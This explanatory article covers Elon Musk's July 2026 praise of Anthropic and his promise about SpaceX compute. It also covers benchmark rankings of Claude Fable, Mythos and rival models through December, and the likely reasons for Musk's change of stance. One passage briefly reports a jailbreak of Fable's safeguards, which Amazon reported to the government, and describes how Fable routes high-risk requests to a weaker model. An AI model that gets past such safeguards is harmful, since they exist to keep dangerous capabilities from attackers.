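# Elon Musk's praise of Anthropic's models and his promise not to cut off its SpaceX computing power

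## What Musk said in July 2026, and the background

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly the Claude family, and sells access to them. Since May 2026 it has run part of its business on computers rented from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, an AI developer that competes with Anthropic. On 9 July 2026 Musk replied to a user of X, his social network, who had argued that Anthropic's reliance on these computers gave Musk the power to "kill" the company. Musk said that Anthropic was the leader in AI and that he would never cut it off in a way that seriously harmed it.

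According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk made a striking reversal in his public stance on Anthropic*, the user argued that SpaceXAI now had a frontier model, meaning one close to the best that any developer can build, that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also depended on computing infrastructure that it leased from SpaceXAI, so Musk could cripple a rival by ending the lease and offer his own model instead. The user was quoting a September 2025 post in which Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克对这家公司态度大变，称搞垮它不是我的风格* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the technology site TechCrunch.

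Some accounts, including Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*, date the reply to 10 July. That cannot be right for American time zones, because Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quoted the reply at 5:33 p.m. Eastern time on 9 July. The later date may come from Beijing, where it was then early morning on 10 July.

Musk first addressed the old post, saying "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic." He then called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI" because "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". Mythos and Fable are Anthropic's strongest class of Claude models, a step above Opus 4.8. The user had compared SpaceXAI's new model with Opus 4.8. By using the stronger models as the standard, Musk could accept the user's claims about his own company's model and still put Anthropic ahead.

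The word "released" limits Musk's claim to models that customers could use, so a better unreleased model inside SpaceXAI, OpenAI or Google would not have made him wrong. "Currently" limits it to the time of his remark, but he went on to predict that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon". No product of that name had appeared by 1 September, when Anthropic's newest model of the class was Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that it went straight to the top of one widely used ranking. It is debatable whether Fable 5.1 is the "Mythos 2" Musk had in mind, but he was right that Anthropic would soon have a better model.

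Then came the promise. "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", Musk wrote, and he added that this held "even as a competitor". Such a move was "not my style". He offered four examples of how he treats rivals:

- Tesla, his electric-car company, "open sourced its patents", that is, let others use its inventions.
- Tesla opened its Supercharger charging stations to every competitor, when it could have kept them as a "walled garden".
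- SpaceX launches satellites for companies whose systems compete with its own, and neither raises the price nor imposes unfair terms.
- Even his "worst enemies" may attack him on X.

The satellite launches come closest to Anthropic's situation, since there too a competitor pays SpaceX for something it needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### What the promise leaves open

Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", which is narrower than a promise never to cut it off at all. His promise most plainly rules out the case the user had raised, in which SpaceX shuts Anthropic out while Anthropic has nowhere else to run its models. If SpaceX gave Anthropic enough warning to move its work to other data centers, Musk could end the rental and fairly say he had kept his word. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) notes that either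 company can leave the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk did not say whether he would consider 90 days enough.

The promise doesn't cover several other moves, because they wouldn't ordinarily count as cutting Anthropic off. SpaceX could ask for a higher price, decline to renew when the term runs out, or refuse to rent Anthropic more capacity and keep its newest chips for itself. Musk presented SpaceX's unchanged prices for satellite companies as a point of honour, but he made no such commitment about compute.

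Oddly, the promise as Musk worded it protects Anthropic less as the company finds more compute elsewhere. A cutoff would then hurt less, so Musk would be freer to end the rental without going back on what he wrote. He also didn't say how much harm would count as "badly", so he would presumably judge that himself.

In May, when the two companies announced the rental, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX kept "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause and pointed out that the formal press release did not include it. Musk neither repeated nor withdrew the reservation in July. The most natural reading of his July promise is that he would not cut off the computers to hurt a competitor but might still take them back over harm. This leaves open who decides what counts as harm. As recently as February, Musk had called Anthropic's models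 "misanthropic and evil", in a post covered by Fox Business in *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*.

### The two companies

Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, runs the company. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and by early May they were expected to value it at closer to $900 billion, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It was still privately held at the time of the exchange.

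Musk founded SpaceXAI as xAI, and its models are called Grok. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, and its value soon passed $2 trillion. It officially adopted the name SpaceXAI only in the week of Musk's reply. The Miami Herald recalled that Musk had said in May that SpaceXAI was three years old, Anthropic six, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twelve. He suggested then that the order of the leading developers might look different in another three years.

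The two companies compete directly. On 8 July, one day before Musk's reply, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since SpaceX went public and bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, the Washington Examiner reported. Programming is also one of the main uses for which Anthropic sells Claude. Musk therefore praised a rival's models in the same week that his own company launched one, and he had given no sign that he would stop competing. In May, after critics took the rental of computing power to Anthropic as evidence that Grok had failed, he wrote, "I will never give up. Never," according to an AFP report in The Standard.

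### Compute, and why a rival had it to rent

Compute is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the best-known maker. Developers install GPUs by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. The industry often measures a data center's size in megawatts of electric power.

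An AI company needs computing power for training and inference. To train a model, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A developer can postpone a training run if chips are short, but it has much less room to delay inference, because every customer's question takes some computing when it is asked. The total computing needed for inference rises with the number of customers and the length of their tasks.

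Anthropic ran short of computing power because it grew much faster than it had planned. Axios reported in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an annualised rate of 80-fold, a pace that would multiply its business by 80 if it lasted a full year. No company can build data centers that fast, because a site needs land, buildings, chips and above all electricity, and the planning usually starts years ahead. Anthropic responded in part by limiting how much its customers could use Claude, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article from the news site Puck. The other remedy was to rent computing power from a company with spare chips.

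Musk's AI company had more chips than it needed. It had built a data center named Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok. According to the Puck article, the site began operating after just 122 days, partly because Musk powered it with dozens of gas turbines, which upset people living nearby. A second, larger site in the area, Colossus II, brought the total to well over a million GPUs. Grok's user base grew much more slowly. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, told Axios that the first site had ended up with capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into". Musk's company could keep its own work on Colossus II and rent out the older site.

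Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, announced the deal on 6 May at the company's developer conference in San Francisco. Anthropic would take all of the first data center, Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Euronews' *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* (2026). That was less than a quarter of the GPUs at the two sites, based on the Puck article's total. Later in May, SpaceX disclosed that the price was about $1.25 billion a month.

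The rental has since grown a great deal. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that by November, Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity. SpaceX had also started renting capacity to Google, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the two customers' rent at more than half of what SpaceX earns.

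Google develops its own AI models and also supplies Anthropic with computing power, so renting from a competitor is less unusual in this industry than it may seem. 凤凰网科技 reported that the user on X described Anthropic as wholly dependent on SpaceXAI. If the user did write that, it was an exaggeration. Suddenly losing Colossus 1 in July would have removed a lot of capacity during a shortage, but Anthropic would still have had other computers to use.

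### Mythos and Fable

The models Musk singled out had been on sale only briefly. Anthropic first described Mythos in the spring of 2026 as unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use the same skill, so the company at first gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Masnick and Gellis cover what happened next in *mythos*, a collection of stories on the subject at the technology blog Techdirt.

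On 9 June, Anthropic launched an improved version, Mythos 5, again for vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable is a Mythos model with added safeguards. Bellan (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is a version of Mythos* that Fable blocks its own answers in areas Anthropic considers high-risk and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. These areas include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A customer who asks for help breaking into a network, for example, gets Opus 4.8 at best, while requests outside these areas get something close to the full strength of Mythos.

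Three days after the launch, on 12 June, Anthropic shut off access to both models because the US government had placed them under export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Accounts differ on why. Masnick and Gellis trace the controls to a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. The Washington Examiner wrote that officials were concerned that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos. The government lifted the controls after a review, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When Musk wrote that no company had released anything as good, the public had been able to use Fable for less than two weeks in total, and Mythos was still open only to organisations that Anthropic had approved.

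## Whether Anthropic's models were the best available

On 9 July Musk wrote that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. Results from the broadest independent test supported his claim, although Anthropic's lead shrank to one point at about that time. OpenAI tied Anthropic in the autumn and Google briefly moved ahead, but as of December an Anthropic model leads the same test.

The "best" model can mean the one with the highest test scores, the one most useful for work that people pay for, or the one strongest at a particular task, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 18 June, Musk said that useful intelligence shows more in revenue than in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks used to compare models.

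### Test scores in June and July

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it said Fable 5 had the best scores so far on nearly every benchmark it ran, and that the model's lead grew on long, complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, a score that WaveSpeed's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped* (2026) put at 11 points above Opus 4.8's. Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so outside tests are better evidence.

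The most widely quoted outside test is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on every major developer's models and averages the results. Anthropic gave the company access to Fable 5 before the launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the model at 64.9, about five points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model from any other developer. Fable 5 scored highest on five of the index's ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it answered 53% correctly, over seven percentage points more than Opus 4.8.

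A week later the company changed the index to put more weight on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60, Opus 4.8 at 56, GPT-5.5 at 55 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46. Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 to 60 because the index changed, not the model, so scores from different versions cannot be compared.

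Then several competitors launched models within days of each other. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) records that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July and scored 54. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed within two days and scored 59. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 57 on 16 July. Fable 5 stayed first with 60.

When Musk wrote, Fable led its best rival by five points, or by one point if GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out within about a day of his reply, is counted. A one-point lead is negligible. When Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, scored 61 later in July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) described it as effectively tied with Fable 5 at 60.

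The same figures support much of what the user on X had told Musk. Grok 4.5 came within two points of Opus 4.8 and cost $0.31 per test task, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. On a separate index for coding agents, which are models that write and repair software largely by themselves, Grok 4.5 scored 76, Fable 5 scored 77, and GPT-5.6 Sol led with 80. For programming, then, Musk's claim was out of date by mid-July at the latest.

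### What "released" covers

Musk wrote "Mythos/Fable" as if the two were one model, and they do share the same underlying model. But most customers could buy only Fable, whose safeguards passed some requests to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions, while Anthropic put the figure for ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. A small part of Fable's July score therefore came from the older Opus 4.8.

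Most testers reached Fable through the API, which lets a customer's software send requests straight to a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that an API request that set off the safeguards got only a refusal. Testers then had to choose whether to count the question as a failure or send it on to Opus 4.8, which measures what a customer would get in practice. Artificial Analysis sent these questions on to Opus 4.8.

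Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 in the same way, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. It presumably did at least as well as Fable 5, since it is the same model with fewer restrictions. But the evidence for Musk's claim about Mythos 5 came from Anthropic and customers it had chosen.

If "released" means any customer can buy the model, the claim has to rest on Fable, which customers had barely had the chance to use. Less than three months before the June launch, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this disruptive, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The export controls then kept both models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis marked Fable 5 as unavailable and named Opus 4.8 the most intelligent available model, one point ahead of GPT-5.5. If Musk had written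 his post during those weeks, an Anthropic model would still have led, but not one of the two he named.

Anthropic's shortage of compute also limited access. The company had planned to include Fable in its ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and then to charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. The withdrawal took up more than half of the time Fable was due to be included.

### Usefulness in paid work

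Musk's preference for judging models by revenue has some merit. Businesses that buy a model spend their own money, try it on their own work and can switch to a competitor if it disappoints them. Their experience can partly make up for the known weaknesses of benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a summary of experiments at the research group Epoch AI, lists several: test designers often measure progress against earlier AI instead of against people, they keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. By revenue, Anthropic was doing very well in the spring, growing at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios.

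Revenue also depends on price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same amount of text. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* criticized how little customers got for the higher price, a score only 5.7% higher on the Intelligence Index. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable and cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable. If customers used the two models equally, Anthropic would earn far more, but the extra revenue would be very weak evidence that its model was better.

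Revenue also depends on sales channels. Anthropic sold Fable directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could reach many businesses through a supplier they already had. A newer developer with an equally good model might sell much less. But Anthropic's revenue understated demand, because the company was turning away use that it lacked the chips to serve.

Anthropic's revenue could not show that nobody had released a model as good as Fable, because Fable had been on sale so briefly by 9 July that nearly all of that revenue came from older models. The revenue was, however, decent evidence that Anthropic was "the leader in AI", as Musk also wrote.

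Tests that imitate paid work avoid some of these difficulties. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis gives models tasks from 44 occupations and has a panel of other AI models compare the finished documents in pairs. It converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with human performance set at 1,000. On 16 June Fable 5 had 1,818 and GPT-5.5 had 1,531. By the usual Elo formula, the judges would prefer Fable's work about 84% of the time. A month later Fable 5 had 1,760 and the newer comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 1,748, so the judges would prefer Fable's work about half the time.

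Fable 5 had a clearer lead over OpenAI on AA-Briefcase, a test built from business projects that span several weeks and thousands of files. It scored 1,583, against 1,547 for Kimi K3 and 1,495 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry rankings, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The article adds that votes on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, were consistent with these rankings as of 7 July. Overall, the tests of paid work supported Musk's praise somewhat better than the coding tests did.

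### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Mythos became famous for its cybersecurity skills, and these were also where it differed most from Fable. In the system card for the two models, a document about their abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was the strongest model it had evaluated on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but only modestly better than Mythos Preview, the version that selected organisations had received in the spring. Because of its safeguards, Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8.

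A company without approval for Mythos had no reason to buy Fable for this work, because it could get the same help from Opus 4.8 at half the price.

Mythos was ahead of other companies' models, but not by an enormous margin. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeps a separate version for cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity version, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, which also dates from April. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

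### How the ranking changed by December

Artificial Analysis changed its tests again in September and October, so the scores in this table can be compared only within a row.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's best score on the Intelligence Index | Best score from another company |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| 24 July | Opus 5: 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6: 61 |
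| 9 September | Fable 5.1: 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| 27 October | Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 |
| 17 November | Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 |

Anthropic's lead was widest at the start of September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) said Fable 5.1's score of 66 was the highest it had measured. The lead lasted about a week. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then matched Fable 5.1 on a revised index at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The two models also tied on the index for coding agents.

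OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. If Musk had repeated his July claim in September, he would have been wrong, or at best right only for certain kinds of work.

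In October Anthropic's best performer was Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model. On Epoch's index it tied for first with GPT-6 Astra at 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. That month Artificial Analysis rebuilt its own index around nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5.5 first by one point and Gemini 4 Argon well behind at 50. Opus 5.5 came first in three of the nine tests, GPT-6 Astra in two, and four other models in one each. Google's stronger Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October and scored 60, so for a short time no Anthropic model was at the top.

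Anthropic regained first place with Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November together with Mythos 5.2. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported a price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, during a price war. Within about a week, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra and cut its price to match. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked the new model second. It beat Fable 5.2 on scientific research tasks, robotics and building interactive 3D scenes, but trailed it in difficult physics and factual knowledge.

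These rankings use each model at a very high effort setting, where it uses the most computing on a problem. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the leading model cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, making it the most expensive of the 73 models compared on cost.

That price matters more for paid work than for a ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows new models closely, argues in his review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex or unusually hard tasks.

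The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx test around work where it expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the test's 206 tasks, although they thought it was poor at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

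Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with their successors in November. Those two models topped Epoch's general index, but neither they nor the four others she tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. As of December, Musk's claim still holds on the Intelligence Index, where Anthropic leads by three points, but Anthropic no longer has a clear lead on the tests of paid work.

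In cybersecurity, other models have passed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in the spring. By late October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, six points more than Mythos Preview. The later Mythos models may well be stronger, but restricted access makes that hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's revenue, the measure Musk preferred, grew much more slowly in the third quarter, which began eight days before his reply, than it had in the spring. The company took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, a pace that would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He blamed a weak period for the practical quality of its models, when users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and GPT-6 Astra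 impressed people. He also cited customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from Fable, and mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Only some of these causes concern the quality of the models, so the slowdown is weak evidence that Fable had fallen behind. Mowshowitz expected growth to speed up again in the fourth quarter.

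## Why Musk went from attacking Anthropic to praising it

Musk changed his public position on Anthropic in two steps. On 6 May 2026, the day SpaceX and Anthropic announced the computing rental, he spoke well of the people he had been calling evil. In July he admitted that Anthropic was winning. SpaceX's business interests probably explain much of the change in May, while the quality of Anthropic's models better explains his July admission.

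### What he said and when

In September 2025 Musk wrote that Anthropic had never had a chance of winning. He did not attack the company's character until January 2026, when he joked that its fate was to be "misanthropic", as the Miami Herald recalled. That month he also complained that Anthropic had cut off his engineers' access to Claude's newest programming features. But he granted that the company had done something special in coding, according to 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026), a Chinese article on his reversal.

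Musk's attacks on Anthropic peaked in February, just after it raised $30 billion from investors. He accused it of stealing training data "at massive scale", called its models "misanthropic and evil" and wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". The Miami Herald presents all these remarks as his response to the fundraising, but Business Today connects the one about Western civilization to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company resisted some military uses of its AI.

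Musk's own AI company stood to gain in either case. It competed with Anthropic for investors and customers and marketed Grok as an "anti-woke" model. It had also signed a defence contract on terms that Anthropic refused, Euronews reported. In March Musk asked on X, "Is there a more hypocritical company than Anthropic?"

On 6 May Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior members of Anthropic's team and found them highly competent and concerned with doing the right thing. "No one set off my evil detector," he wrote. He added that Claude would "probably be good" so long as the team kept examining itself critically (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

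About two weeks later, Musk posted a clip of a chimpanzee using a hammer and nails, with the caption "Humans using Mythos as seen by Mythos". Business Today called this a swipe at Anthropic, but it could equally be an uneasy compliment, because the joke depends on Mythos being far cleverer than its users. The post is weak evidence that Musk had turned hostile again.

At the end of June, Musk said that Grok 4.5 was close to Claude Opus in internal tests and might overtake it, according to 新智元. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. In his reply of 9 July, he wrote "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic", which most naturally reads as taking back only his September 2025 forecast. He neither withdrew nor repeated his February comments about the company's values.

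In September he went further and sided with Anthropic on AI risk. Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." Two days later he said on a podcast that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

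This agreement required little of Musk. Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own development. A slowdown would also give SpaceXAI and other companies behind the leader time to catch up. Still, Musk had called Anthropic a hypocrite in March, and six months later he was telling people to take its staff at their word.

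By 11 November he was mocking the company again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) describes his sarcastic remark that Anthropic might itself create the superintelligence it fears (an AI far more capable than any human). The remark is closer to his March complaint about hypocrisy than to his February claim that Claude was evil. It doesn't contradict his July praise either, since a company would need very good models to create a superintelligence.

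### Better models

Musk said in July that he had changed his mind because Anthropic had released better models than anyone else, and he acknowledged that his earlier forecast had been wrong. The Washington Examiner likewise linked the reversal to the launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The admission was awkward for Musk, which is a reason to believe it. He made it a day after the launch of Grok 4.5, when the user had given him an obvious opening to promote his own model. He had also conceded in January that Anthropic was good at coding, months before it paid him any rent, so his respect for its models predated the rental. The benchmark results of early July mostly supported his view.

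Fable 5 came out on 9 June, almost five weeks after the "evil detector" post, so it cannot have caused the change in May. Musk may already have been impressed by what he had heard about Mythos Preview, but the reason he gave on 6 May was the character of Anthropic's staff, not the strength of its models.

Having good models also doesn't disprove the accusations Musk made in February. If a company hated humanity, a stronger model would make it more dangerous. Better models can explain why he dropped his forecast, but he needed some other reason to stop calling Anthropic evil.

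The date of the July post is weak evidence of when Musk changed his mind. He was replying to someone who had brought up his old forecast that day, and he might have given the same answer in mid-June if asked. His boast at the end of June doesn't rule this out, because he was comparing Grok with Opus, not the stronger Fable.

### Meeting Anthropic's staff

The meeting is a much more plausible explanation for the change in May. Musk had attacked Anthropic's character, and spending time with the people who run a company is a sensible way to judge its character. According to Axios, the meeting took place in the week before the announcement, and Musk himself said, "After that, I was ok leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic".

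Musk's history also makes such a check plausible. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, that he remembers Musk as one of the loud voices calling AI a threat to humanity's existence. Someone with that fear might well want to meet a developer's leaders before handing them a whole data center.

But on 6 May, Musk needed to explain why he was about to rent a data center to a company he had called evil three months earlier. A good impression of its staff was the most convenient explanation, whether or not it had influenced his decision.

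Two companies would normally need more than a week to negotiate a rental this large, so the talks had probably started before Musk formed his favourable view. The meeting may have been a real test that Anthropic could have failed, or it may equally have been a courtesy near the end of a negotiation that both sides wanted to finish. News accounts do not establish who proposed the meeting or how far the talks had got.

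In the same sentence, Musk also gave the practical reason that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus II. If SpaceXAI had still needed the older site for Grok, he would presumably have kept it, however much he liked Anthropic's people.

### A customer in time for the share sale

Analysts who spoke to Roytburg thought SpaceX made the deal because of its coming share sale, and that it had little to do with Anthropic as a company. On 1 April, SpaceX had confidentially filed its registration statement, the document a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. It was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion.

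To reach that value, SpaceX needed investors to see it as more than a rocket company. Roytburg points out that shares of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon, which run the largest cloud-computing businesses, cost about twice as much per dollar of expected profit as shares of the aerospace companies Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Investors who thought of SpaceX partly as a cloud business might therefore pay more for its shares. Renting an entire data center to a well-known AI developer was the best evidence SpaceX could offer them that it was one.

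The rental also solved an embarrassing problem for Musk's AI company, which was using only 11% of its chips' potential, according to a report cited by Axios. It was unclear how much of this came from weak demand and how much from inefficient use. Axios said renting out Colossus 1 let SpaceX avoid writing down the value of its assets by several billion dollars just before going public.

The order of events supports this explanation for the change in spring. Musk made his last clearly hostile remark in March, SpaceX filed on 1 April, and by 6 May he was complimenting Anthropic, which he was about to present to investors as a customer. He would have found it difficult to keep calling it evil while asking investors to value its rent payments to SpaceX.

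The share sale is a weaker explanation for what Musk said in July. SpaceX had completed it in June, so he no longer needed to win over buyers before a listing. He still had shareholders to please, but they owned Grok as well as the data centers, and it is hard to see how they gained from hearing that a competitor had better models. They had more to gain from his promise not to cut Anthropic off, because other companies considering renting from SpaceX would want assurance that it would not use their dependence against them. A commercial motive therefore explains the promise more easily than it explains the praise.

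Musk resumed mocking Anthropic in November, by which time its commitments to SpaceX had grown enormously. If the rent explained his goodwill, he should have been kinder then than he was in July. This is weak evidence against the crudest version of the commercial explanation, because Anthropic needed the chips and was unlikely to leave over a joke, so Musk could mock it with little risk. A serious campaign against Anthropic's character, like the one in February, would have been a better test, but there is no good evidence of one since the rental began. IBTimes UK did put "Misanthropic and Evil" in a headline on 20 November, but the phrase dates from February.

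### A shared rivalry with OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and later fell out bitterly with Sam Altman, its chief executive. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI leaders who left to start a competitor. Axios quoted an X post about the rental by Ben Pouladian, who researches the technology market: "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk earned money and relieved the worst problem of OpenAI's biggest competitor.

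Musk warmed to Anthropic while he was suing its rival over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. The three-week trial opened at about the time he met Anthropic's leaders, and SpaceX and Anthropic announced the computing rental during the trial. In July, he named Anthropic the leader in AI on the same day that OpenAI released its latest model to the public.

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI cannot by itself explain why he changed his stance on Anthropic in May. He had been suing OpenAI since 2024, yet in February and March he was attacking Anthropic almost as fiercely as he attacked Altman. At most, the trial made an old grievance more pressing and an alliance with Anthropic more attractive.

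Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had ended before he praised Anthropic in July. The jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By September, his rivalry with OpenAI seemed to have less influence on what he said about Anthropic. Altman also agreed with Amodei's essay, and Musk named the staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic as people worth believing.

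Throughout the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was sour grapes, meant to slow its growth and help his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that was right, Musk was hostile to OpenAI at least partly because it was a competitor. Anthropic was also a competitor, and by July he considered it the stronger of the two. Anthropic's rental of SpaceX computing power is then the most obvious reason he treated the two companies so differently.

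### How far the explanations can be separated

Musk could easily have had all four reasons. Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argued in May that he had plenty of reasons to make the deal but would not have made it if he had been ahead. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick similarly thought that a company trying to stay at the frontier would not give up computing capacity. In a post that Ji quotes, he called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model".

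On this view, the commercial explanation depends partly on the quality of the models. Demand for Claude exceeded demand for Grok, which made Anthropic a valuable customer for SpaceX's computing power and made Musk's forecast look foolish.

It is much harder to know whether Musk would have praised Anthropic if it weren't paying SpaceX rent. The best comparison would be a company with equally good models that paid SpaceX nothing. OpenAI came close in July, but Musk had just lost a lawsuit against it, so either the lack of rent or the feud could explain why he didn't praise it. Google has also rented from SpaceX, but its models were well behind in July, so it isn't a useful comparison either.

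It is also unclear how much of his February criticism Musk believed. He attacked Anthropic just after its fundraising, which suggests that competition was part of the reason. If he was mostly disparaging a competitor, he may never have changed his mind about Anthropic's character and just had less reason to attack it once it was paying him. The meeting matters much more if he meant what he said.

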